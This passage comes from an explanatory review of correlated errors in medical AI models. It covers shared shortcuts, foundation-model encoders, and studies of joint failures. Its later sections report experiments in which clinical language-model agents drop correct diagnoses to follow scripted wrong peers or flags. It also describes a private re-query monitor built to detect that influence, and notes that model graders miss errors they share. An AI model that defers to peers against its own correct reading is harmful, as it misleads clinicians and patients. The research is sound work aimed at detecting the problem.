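Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if they kept their human evaluators than if both used the algorithm.

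The proof looks for a tipping point. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human and the rival already uses it, a firm does better with its own evaluator, because a fresh ranking may correct the first one's mistakes. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm does better by buying it too. Somewhere between, the firm gains nothing by switching. Let W be the combined value of the two hires, with subscripts for the rankings the firms use, A for algorithm and H for human. U(H) is the average value of the hire when a firm chooses first with a human ranking. U(H after A) and U(H after H) are the values when it chooses second with a human ranking, after a rival that used the algorithm or a human. At the tipping point:

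W(AA) = U(H) + U(H after A) < U(H) + U(H after H) = W(HH)

The inequality is the second condition. If the algorithm is only slightly better than at the tipping point, both firms strictly prefer to buy it, and the combined value is still lower than with two human evaluators.

The conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in others. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that they also hold for three candidates when the errors are normally distributed. In another common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses they calculated are modest. In one example with three candidates, the combined value fell by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm improves the decisions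 even if everyone uses it.

Diagnosis does not fit the theorem's central assumption, because a patient diagnosed by one model can still be diagnosed by another. If two hospitals with separate patients replace their own readers with the same more accurate model, the average decision improves at both. The theorem would fit better where clinics select patients for scarce places. For example, when two clinical trials recruit from the same patients, a patient who joins one may be unavailable to the other.

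An independent second look does help in diagnosis, but for a simpler reason than the theorem gives. Suppose two radiologists read every scan, each misses 15% of tumours, and either can call the patient back. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2.25%. A model that misses 10% does better than either radiologist alone, but if both follow it, they miss 10% together. Real radiologists overlook some of the same tumours, so 2.25% is optimistic, but the pair would still miss fewer than the model as long as each radiologist caught more than a third of the tumours the other missed. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, because either can call a patient back.

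### Answers that no test included

Single-model tests also reveal little about a group whose models receive each other's answers. A model tested alone never gets such answers, so the test doesn't show how it responds when one is wrong.

Suppose an X-ray model and a model that reads patient records each decide whether a patient has pneumonia. Each gives the wrong answer for 10% of patients, independently of the other, so both are wrong for 1%. A hospital then shows the X-ray model's answer to the records model, which copies it for a random half of patients. When the X-ray model is wrong, the records model is now wrong 55% of the time, because it is wrong for every patient where it copies the answer and for a tenth of the rest. The share of patients that both models get wrong rises from 1% to 5.5%.

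The records model's overall error rate is still 10%, but it now makes more mistakes when the X-ray model is wrong and fewer when the X-ray model is right. Even a test run after the hospital connected the two models would miss this change if it reported only each model's accuracy. The adoption rate of one half is invented, and researchers have only recently begun to measure real adoption rates in clinical models.

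Models can also depend on the same outside information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which discusses voting groups of AI agents, gives the examples of a corrupted search index and a software tool that several agents use. Two medical assistants from different companies that share no training data could both look up a dose in the same faulty database. If each company tests its product with a correct copy of the database, neither test will reveal the problem. Tests of a finished product also can't cover errors that reach later models through training data.

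### Is it enough to test every model for the same cue?

Single-model tests can reveal a shared weakness if somebody knows which cue to test. In the example of the shared shortcut, a hospital could test each model on patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Each model would be wrong about all of these patients, so the hospital would know, without comparing the models' answers, that they fail together.

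Within any group of patients, the models' individual error rates guarantee some joint failures only when those rates are high enough. If three models are each wrong about 90% of the patients with a misleading cue, all three must be wrong about at least 70% of them. If each is wrong about 40%, all three could be wrong about anywhere from 0% to 40%. The modest gap that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found between films with and without drains is closer to the second case.

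Comparing the models' answers patient by patient can find joint failures that nobody thought to look for, because it doesn't depend on a suspected or labelled cue. It requires the correct diagnoses and all the models' answers for the same patients. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the auditor needs no access to the models' inner workings, but that privacy rules can make it hard to link one person's results across organisations. Linking them should be easier within one hospital.

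### Hard cases without a shortcut

A more serious objection is that models can fail together because some cases are hard. Three networks that share no data and use no shortcut may all miss a faint fracture.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that, in theory, the probability of a wrong majority would fall exponentially with the number of versions if failures were rare and independent.

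In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version passed its own acceptance test of 200 cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases. Six versions never failed, and every other version was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been about 127 such cases.

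Some of the programmers made the same mistake. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be inherently harder and lead different programmers to the same faults.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how much difficulty alone can do. Let θ(x) be the share of all independently written versions that fail on input x. For two versions picked at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is:

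P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even versions written without contact will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Half the time both coins have a 40% chance of landing tails, and half the time both have a 60% chance. Each coin lands tails 50% of the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

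The effect can be much larger for diagnosis. Suppose three unrelated models are each wrong on 5% of easy films and 30% of hard ones, and a fifth of films are hard. Each model is wrong on 10% of films overall, as before. All three are wrong on 0.55% of patients, and the majority is wrong on 4.9%. If their errors were independent, these rates would be 0.1% and 2.8%. The homogenization ratio is 5.5, even though the models have only the patients in common.

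A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove that the models share a shortcut. Eckhardt and Lee's work also implies that adding models to a vote makes it more likely to be wrong on any input where more than half of the possible versions fail. If most products on the market rely on chest drains, buying more products will make the vote worse for patients on whom that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Telling a hard film from a shared shortcut

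One response is to account for difficulty before looking for shared errors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) did this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using one collection of 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another of 451 models' answers to 11,994. Earlier studies had found that such models agree much more than their accuracy would predict. When the researchers accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

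But the researchers estimated difficulty from the same answers, so a question counted as hard if many of the models got it wrong. If all the models share a shortcut, the cases in which it misleads them will also look hard, and the calculation will attribute the shared failure to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common. The excess agreement among them shrank to the level of noise. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right.

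They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors. They advise others to decide in advance which causes of agreement to allow for, include models that differ from one another, and check whether the conclusion survives other reasonable choices. In the larger collection, some excess agreement remained, and the models clustered more by who had built them than by which subjects they were good at, which is evidence of a shared origin. For the smaller collection, the researchers could not tell whether the agreement came from hard questions or similar models.

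When every model fails a patient, the cause makes no difference to the patient or to the bounds. A second model that is wrong about the same patients offers no protection, whether their films are hard to read or a drain has misled both models. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If a film is hard for everyone to read, replacing one of the models with a differently trained one may not help much, and the patient may need another kind of scan. If the models failed because of a shortcut, a model that doesn't use it could get the film right, and so might a doctor who reads the film before seeing the models' answers.

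Radiologists can provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Films that most radiologists read correctly and all the models get wrong are good places to look for a shared shortcut, although radiologists can also miss signs that a model could use. Editing the films would give more direct evidence. If three models wrongly diagnose a collapsed lung and all three get it right once someone convincingly removes the drain from the image, the drain caused the joint failure. If they are still wrong, the film may be hard, or the models may share a cue that nobody has thought of.

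## Do medical models make the same mistakes?

Two medical models can be similar in how they represent images internally, in the answers they give, or in which patients they get wrong. Only shared errors show that one model can't be used to catch the other's mistakes, and there is little evidence about them. The most direct comparison had two models and two dermatologists judge the same skin images.

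### Two skin models and two dermatologists

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested two models on 656 images of skin lesions from the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection. The models had to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and a biopsy had established the correct answer for each. ModelDerm is publicly available, and DeepDerm comes from the academic literature. Neither was trained on any of these images.

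The two models were both wrong about an image, and both right, more often than independent errors would predict. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more. Of the 656 images, both dermatologists were wrong about 155 and both were right about 356, which leaves 145 where only one was right. Together they made 2 × 155 + 145 = 455 errors, an average error rate of 35%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about at most (455 / 2)² / 656, or about 79 images. The actual number was nearly twice that, so a second dermatologist who looks only at the same photograph is far from an independent check.

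Toups and colleagues then divided the images into three groups by skin tone, averaging about 220 images each. For the darkest skin, the models' rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent errors, or about 18 images in a group of average size. For the lightest skin, it was 1.5 points below. Earlier work had shown that these models and dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin. Toups and colleagues found that a second model is also less likely to correct the first one's mistakes on dark skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones, but with groups this small, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

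Models can fail together just because they all underdiagnose cancer. Suppose a quarter of lesions are malignant, and two unrelated models each miss half of the malignant ones and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Each model is wrong about 20% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 4% of images, but the actual figure is 7% because most of the errors fall on the malignant lesions. In an extreme case of this, a third model that Toups and colleagues tested called nearly every lesion benign and found only 6% of the cancers, so they left it out of the main analysis. Adding it increased both the excess of joint failures and the gap between skin tones.

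The dermatologists' answers also roughly show which images were hard. On images that both dermatologists got right, the two models failed together almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. The excess joint failures were on images that both dermatologists got wrong, although the models were also both right on those images more often than expected. A shared shortcut that misled the models on images doctors find easy should have caused excess joint failures on those images too.

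Toups and colleagues speculate that when an image contains little useful information, models rely heavily on the same few features, which may be spurious. They did not test this, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from so few images and only two doctors.

### When one product improves

The same paper examined nine commercial systems outside medicine, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. In all eleven datasets, joint failures were more common than they would have been if the systems had erred independently. On recordings of spoken digits, for example, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

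Hard cases probably explain part of this, as they do for diagnosis, but not all of it. The excess remained even for pictures of faces whose emotion the human annotators largely agreed on.

The researchers had results from 2020 to 2022, so they could see which errors disappeared when a company improved its system. Cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improved system could have corrected, but on average only 10% of the errors it did correct. After one update, the error rate of Amazon's system for judging texts fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong did not change. Amazon's system corrected 78 of these reviews and began to misclassify 78 others that both competitors already got wrong.

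If medical products behave the same way, an update to one of them will mostly help patients whom another product already diagnoses correctly. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared training data and shared components contribute to joint failures, but the companies disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to check.

### How one encoder reaches many products

Medical researchers know more about one kind of shared component, the encoder, which is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an internal representation. Developers can take the encoder from a foundation model, leave it unchanged, and train a small classifier to predict a diagnosis from those numbers. This needs far fewer labelled images than training a whole network.

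Reusing foundation models is now common in research. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found 705 studies that adapted existing foundation models to medical images. Only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent external data.

If an encoder gives similar numbers to all images from one hospital, every classifier built on it can easily identify that hospital. If two companies' training data both link the hospital to a disease, their classifiers can learn the same link even if the companies have no contact. The encoder can also make classifiers fail together without a shortcut. If it discards the faint line of a small fracture, no classifier that receives only its numbers can find the fracture.

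*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of building on an encoder. Retraining the whole network may overwrite a bias in the encoder, but a developer who leaves the encoder unchanged is more likely to pass the bias on, because the encoder still computes the same numbers from each image.

Glocker and colleagues studied an encoder that its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Customers could send it an image and receive the numbers it produced, but could not alter the encoder. Glocker and colleagues built three classifiers on it, from a single layer to a network with five hidden layers, and tested them on CheXpert films. They measured performance as the share of sick patients a classifier found minus the share of healthy ones it wrongly flagged.

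All three classifiers did worse for the same groups of patients. For Black patients, performance in detecting pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below each classifier's average across all groups. For women, performance in recognising films with no abnormality was 6.8% to 7.8% below average. A conventional network trained on the same CheXpert films had smaller gaps between groups, which suggests the encoder contributed to the gaps. But the three classifiers also shared their training films and labels. These figures are also group averages, and two classifiers can do equally badly for Black patients overall while making errors on different people.

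### Tissue images grouped by hospital

The effect of hospitals on encoders is clearest in pathology. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and differences in the dyes, procedures and scanners make images from different laboratories look different. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether ten foundation models grouped images more by cancer type or by medical centre, using 2,000 small image patches from five cancer types and five centres.

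For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar internal representations. They then calculated a robustness index over the whole collection:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If a typical patch had 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75. A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre is included in both numbers. An index below 1 means that the model groups images more strongly by centre than by cancer type.

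Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and Virchow2 scored 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its representations with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for the cancer type.

These results show that the models encode the centre. To find out whether this leads to errors, de Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images. By chance, about 20% of misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own centre. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The other models showed the same tendency to varying degrees.

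This is unusually good evidence that a specific cue causes errors. The choice of classifier matters, though, because a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the whole representation, while a trained one can learn to ignore the parts that identify the centre.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres with the PathoROB benchmark. All 20 models were sensitive to differences between centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised scale and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

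Kömen and colleagues also found that a lack of robustness can cause serious diagnostic errors. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes an example in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy. The sample came from a hospital that had previously supplied almost only healthy tissue.

Two products with different encoders could therefore both recognise the same hospital. Whether they fail the same patients also depends on which diagnoses were common among that hospital's samples in each company's training data. If the hospital sent the first company mostly healthy samples and the second mostly tumours, the first product might miss cancers in the hospital's patients while the second raised false alarms about healthy ones. The products are more likely to fail the same patients if both companies train on the same public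 collection.

### Similar representations are not shared errors

Encoders that all recognise the hospital may still represent images very differently in other respects. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues compared 18 public models on 2,500 chest X-rays in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026). For each X-ray, they listed the ten others that a model represented most similarly, then counted how many were also on another model's list.

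On average, the lists from two models shared fewer than one film in ten (0.091). Random lists would have an overlap of 0.004, and the overlap between these models and an untrained network was 0.036. For pathology images, the overlap between models reached 0.300. For each type of image, the two models with the most similar representations shared a training method or a starting point. Such connections can be hard to tell from a product's name. For example, LLaVA-Med, a medical model, uses an unmodified copy of an image encoder from CLIP, a general-purpose model.

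The low overlap on chest X-rays is probably a poor guide to whether these models make the same mistakes. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on the same films with the same labels, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks in each pair still shared only 0.062 to 0.100 of their nearest films, and it would be surprising if their errors had as little in common.

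The models' representations also contain much the same information, arranged differently. The researchers trained classifiers on one encoder's output and applied them to another's after a simple mathematical conversion, which they fitted on 4,096 X-rays without diagnoses. The classifiers kept an average of 98.7% of their original AUC across 14 findings. Without the conversion, they did no better than chance. Two encoders can therefore produce very different lists of similar X-rays and still give a classifier nearly the same basis for a diagnosis, and perhaps for a shortcut.

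Models whose representations were more like the others' were not significantly more accurate. The rank correlation between a model's average overlap with the others and its accuracy was −0.185 (p = 0.463). With only 18 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.47 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant in an ordinary test. A moderate relationship therefore remains possible, but these results don't support treating similarity to other models as a sign of quality.

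The models in the study agreed about some films more than others. The collection a film came from explained 48% of this variation in overlap, compared with 10% for the medical findings. Overlap was highest, at 0.334, for films of children from a Vietnamese hospital, but the sample contained only 38 of them. If two models merely placed these films together and ordered them at random, each film's ten neighbours would come from the same 37 films, and the overlap would already be 0.27. The overlap is therefore high mostly because all the models can tell the children's films from the rest, which explains part of the collection's effect.

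By contrast, pairs of models agreed no more about films from the same scanner manufacturer than about films from different ones, even though a simple classifier could identify the manufacturer from the models' representations with 86% accuracy. A cue that many models encode therefore does not necessarily make their representations alike.

### Similar answers with different explanations

Comparing models' answers is a more direct way to look for shared errors, but it can also mislead. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks of different designs to detect lung cancer on CT images from an Iraqi hospital. The networks' accuracies were 98.6%, 97.9% and 93.8%, and the correlation between their predicted probabilities was about 0.99 for every pair.

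The researchers used LIME to compare how the networks reached their answers. This method divides an image into regions, hides many combinations of them, and estimates how much each region affects the network's answer. The correlation between two networks' explanations was only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached nearly the same diagnoses by using different parts of the images.

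That conclusion may be too strong. LIME's estimates can vary between runs. The researchers did not report how well two runs on the same network agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the low correlation reflects real differences between the networks.

The high correlation between the answers is also weak evidence about errors, because networks that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. The best and worst networks differ in accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, so they must have given different answers on at least 4.9% of the test images. The three networks can't all have been wrong on more than 1.4% of the test images, because that is the best network's error rate. The researchers set aside a tenth of the collection's 1,190 images for testing, so 1.4% is one or two images.

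When the networks were wrong, LIME tended to highlight areas outside the lungs, such as the chest wall or the background. This happened with all three designs, so they may share a weakness. But those areas contain many possible cues, and different networks may have used different ones on different patients.

Some evidence suggests that different encoders correct one another's errors. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compared 19 pathology models on 31 tasks, using about 9,500 slides from 13 groups of patients. Combining the predictions of CONCH and Virchow2 outperformed the individual models in 55% of the tasks. The researchers attribute the improvement to encoders learning complementary features from different training data.

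Combining models can only improve on the individual models if their errors differ at least partly. But the average score can improve even if the models still fail together on the same cases. Nineteen of the 31 tasks involved biomarkers, and the Warwick study found that networks may predict biomarkers from other traits of the tumour. Two models that do this in different ways could score better together without either one detecting the biomarker itself.

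### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors covers language models and is not about medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
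|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it differs from the rate of joint failure. It is useful only when models choose among several diagnoses, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. If two models are wrong but disagree, a doctor at least has a reason to look again, but the same wrong diagnosis from both looks like confirmation.

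Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and design. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a shared origin explains shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

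The finding about accuracy and the result for the 18 medical encoders, where more accurate models were not more alike, could both be true. Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers, while Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared internal representations, and accurate models could easily share errors without representing images in the same way.

The questions may explain some of the agreement between language models. If a question has one wrong option that is much more plausible than the others, unrelated models would tend to choose it. A later analysis by Jo and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of each question, which removed most of the excess agreement in similar data. Diagnoses can also have plausible wrong options, so medical language models may show the same pattern, but these figures don't measure how often they do.

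Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one language model grades another. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A developer who uses one model to check another's diagnoses could likewise miss the errors that both models make.

### Joint errors and a named cue

Very little of this evidence connects the errors that models share to a particular cue. Toups and colleagues counted the images that both skin models got wrong, but did not identify a cue that caused the errors. De Jong and colleagues traced errors to the medical centre, but examined each encoder separately.

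Chest drains offer the closest evidence that several models rely on the same known cue. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several models trained to match images with text. All of them detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better on films with drains than on films without. The paper used a precision–recall score, which reflects both how many of the collapsed lungs a model finds and how many of the cases it flags are correct.

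As in the earlier drain studies, this gap does not prove that the models rely on drains. Scoring each model separately also can't show whether the models missed the same untreated patients.

Products with different network designs may still make the same errors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across the four large public collections of chest X-rays in which no design remained reliable when the source of the X-rays changed. The characteristics of the datasets mattered more than the network design, so models trained on the same collection may share weaknesses.

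## What happens when clinical AI agents see one another's answers?

The models compared so far had no contact with each other. Some developers now build clinical systems as committees of language-model agents that work on the same patient's case. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, which often give it a role such as radiologist. The agents write their answers to a shared transcript, and each receives that transcript along with the case before it answers again. A vote or another agent then turns their answers into one diagnosis.

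The idea of letting clinical agents see one another's answers comes from hospital case conferences, where one specialist can correct another. A committee of agents can do the same only if an agent that is right keeps its answer when the others are wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They warn that errors acceptable in one system could compound in a network. Much of their report concerns agents with competing goals, but a clinical committee can fail even though its agents share a goal. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give an agent the same case with and without the other agents' answers.

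### The same agent with and without peers

Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Agents Catching Agents*. Cajas Ordóñez also led the work on the ShortKit-ML toolkit. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for other companies' models. The cases were medical exam questions, questions based on radiology reports, chest X-rays and intensive-care records.

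The researchers first tested the effect of cues without showing the models any peers' answers. In the text questions, they changed the order of the options, the relative length of the correct option, or the number of words an option shared with the question. On 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US licensing exam questions, these edits changed 5–6% of Flash's answers and 9–16% of Flash-Lite's. A model may also answer the same question differently the second time, so the researchers repeated unchanged questions to measure this noise. The changes in Flash's answers were within the noise, as were some of those in Flash-Lite's.

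The researchers drew a cable-like line, a corner tag, a laterality marker or a watermark on X-rays, away from the relevant anatomy. On 35 NIH films, these marks changed 20–34% of the yes-or-no readings, depending on the mark, but 23% also changed when the unmarked films were read again. Only the watermark clearly exceeded this noise, by 11 percentage points, or four films. On 834 films from Boston, no mark differed from the noise by more than about three points. The repeat readings ran with more randomness than the main experiment, which exaggerates the noise and could hide a small effect.

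For the main experiment, the agent answered each case in two conditions. In the isolated condition, it received only the case. In the shared condition, it also received messages from one or two peers who asserted a particular wrong answer. The peers were not working agents, because the researchers had scripted what they said. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent gives the peers' answer, and

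contagion = adoption rate with peers visible − adoption rate without them

A case counts as an adoption only if the agent gives the peers' answer when it can see that answer and a different one when it can't. This excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Like editing a metal marker out of an X-ray, the comparison changes only the suspected influence.

When one peer asserted an arbitrary wrong option, the agent changed none of 20 MedQA answers. When two peers asserted the same wrong option, the agent changed 15 of 40 (37.5%), and in 12 of those 15 cases it had been right on its own. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although 0 of 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The researchers always chose a wrong option that the agent had not given alone, so the rate of giving that option without peers was zero by design.

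People also give in to a unanimous group. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, participants went along with the group in about 32% of trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which exposes models to seven peers with the same wrong answer, uses those experiments as its benchmark. Asch's participants compared the lengths of lines, which is much easier than a medical exam, so the similar percentages do not mean that the agent is about as independent as a person.

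### What made peers persuasive

A single peer was far more persuasive when it gave reasons. On a harder set of MedQA questions, agents adopted a wrong answer 85% of the time when two peers supported it with reasons that cited details of the case. With only one such peer, the rate was 12 points lower, at 73%. Keeping both peers but replacing their detailed reasons with generic ones also lowered the rate by 12 points. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that the second peer has the effect and the reasons do not, but on these figures the two mattered about equally.

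The agent was also more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when the peer sounded confident. When only the wording of the answer changed, the agent adopted it in 42 of 100 cases if the peer sounded certain and in 14 if the peer hedged. In 29 cases the agent adopted only the confident version, and in one case it adopted only the hedged version.

The instructions for the discussion also affected how often the agent adopted the wrong answer. With no particular instructions, it did so on 64% of 120 hard MedQA questions. When the researchers presented the discussion as a critical review, the rate fell to 12%. On two other sets of text questions, it fell from 74% to 28% and from 72% to 37%. These rates cover only wrong advice. An agent given the critical-review instructions might also reject good advice more often, so a hospital would need both rates to know whether the instructions help.

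The researchers also replaced the peers with an incorrect flag from an automated pre-screening system. On MedQA, the flag raised adoption of the wrong answer by 26 percentage points for Flash and 22 for Flash-Lite. On the other two sets of text questions, it raised adoption by between 27 and 53 points. The earlier example of a records model used an invented copying rate of one half, which is near the top of this range.

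### Wrong readings of X-rays

On the NIH films, two peers described as radiologists gave the wrong reading. The agent gave the same wrong reading on 97–100% of films when it could see their answers and on 40–46% when it could not. Contagion was about the same (0.54 to 0.57) for all four drawn marks, including those that had no effect on their own. On the Boston films, making the watermark three times as opaque did not increase contagion either.

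The marks therefore contributed almost nothing, and the peers' messages caused nearly all of the effect. This may be partly because the messages arrive as text, which vision-language models can rely on more than the image. The researchers chose the peers' wrong reading in advance, so no peer reached it by relying on a mark. The experiment therefore does not show a shortcut passing from one agent to another, though the phrase "shortcut cascades" in the paper's subtitle might suggest that it does.

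The NIH results also rest on only 35 films from ten patients, with 12 films from one patient and 8 from another. Allowing for this uneven sampling, the 95% interval for a contagion of 0.54 runs from 0.36 to 0.68. Every film showed the finding, yet the agent on its own missed it on more than 40% of them. Since that is little better than guessing, the agent had little accuracy to lose by following another's answer.

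Two of the drawn marks also had a technical fault: they contained text, and the shape of the letters depended on the version of the imaging software. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on 417 Boston films, about half the individual outcomes changed, which they attribute to the letters. If they are right, a small difference in typeface can alter the agent's readings, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the marks barely matter.

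One part of the study needed no drawing because it used 150 CheXpert films that already showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The researchers asked the agent whether a device was present, and alone it answered correctly on 143 films. When two peers presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong answer, the agent did too on 92 of the 150 films (61%), including 85 of the 143 it had read correctly alone. A false pre-screening flag with no peers changed only one answer. The researchers did not independently repeat the isolated reading in this part, so the 61% is an adoption rate, not a measure of contagion. Still, ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain 92 errors from an agent that was right 95% of the time alone.

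On the intensive-care records, the agent had to predict which patients would die in hospital. Working alone, it correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of the 115 patients, but when two senior peers gave the wrong prediction, it agreed with them for all 115.

### Asking again in private

When a committee of agents is in use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested a way to measure peer influence without knowing the correct diagnosis. A monitoring program records the answer the peers agree on, then privately re-queries the agent by giving it the same case without the transcript. The program flags the case if the agent agreed with its peers in the committee but gives a different answer in private. The table compares this private re-query with flagging every case where the agent agrees with its peers.

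| Cases | False-positive rate, private re-query | False-positive rate, flagging every agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA questions | 11% | 100% |
| Questions from Boston radiology reports | 18% | 100% |
| NIH films | 13% | 94% |
| Boston films that the agent read correctly alone | 21% | 81% |
| Intensive-care records | 22% | 100% |

For the text questions and the intensive-care records, the researchers added runs in which both peers gave the correct answer, and counted any flag in those runs as a false positive. But the program flags such a case only when the agent is wrong in private and right in the committee, which means the peers improved its answer. The intensive-care records produced 33 false positives, the same as the number of patients the agent had got wrong alone. The private re-query therefore detected influence correctly on those records, but it could not distinguish good influence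 from bad.

It was less reliable on X-rays, where it missed 21% of the adoptions on NIH films and 25% on the selected Boston films. When the researchers included Boston films that the agent had misread when working alone, only 48% of the flags were correct.

A language model that read only the transcript did better on the two sets of text questions in the table, finding 93% of adoptions with no false positives. On the NIH films, it flagged the same cases as the rule that flags every agreement. It was not given the films, so it could not judge whether the peers' reading was plausible.

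### Is deferring to peers a shortcut?

A peer's answer, like a chest drain, reflects an earlier diagnosis rather than the disease itself, so it misleads whenever that diagnosis is wrong. An agent that follows its peers will look accurate in any test where the peers are accurate.

There are also good reasons not to call this a shortcut. Nobody trained these agents on cases where peers' answers accompanied the diagnosis, so there is no spurious correlation in a dataset to audit. And agreement is often good evidence. Suppose an agent is right with probability a on a yes-or-no question, and two independent peers, each right with probability p, both contradict it. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, then:

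odds that the peers are right = [p / (1 − p)]² × (1 − a) / a

Suppose an agent disagrees with two peers that gave the same answer. If all three are right 80% of the time and make errors independently, the odds are 16 × ¼, or 4 to 1, in favour of the peers, and the agent should change its answer. If the peers are copies of one model that always answer alike, the second adds no information, so the factor of 16 falls to 4 and the odds are even. Real committees often run on a single underlying model, and language models frequently choose the same wrong answer without any contact, so their agreement deserves much less weight than the first calculation gives it.

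By this reasoning, even the CheXpert result could be sensible behaviour. If two senior radiologists read the films independently and were each as accurate as the agent, the agent would be right to follow them. The effect of hedging also fits an agent that weighs evidence, since it should give less weight to an uncertain peer's answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures how conformity also depends on a model's own uncertainty.

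The MedQA results allow a rough estimate of when deferring helps. Two wrong peers cost the agent a correct answer in 12 of 40 cases. The seven false positives on MedQA all came from the 40 runs with correct peers, so those peers gained it a correct answer in 7 of 40. If q is the share of agreements in which the peers are right, gains and losses balance when

7q = 12(1 − q)

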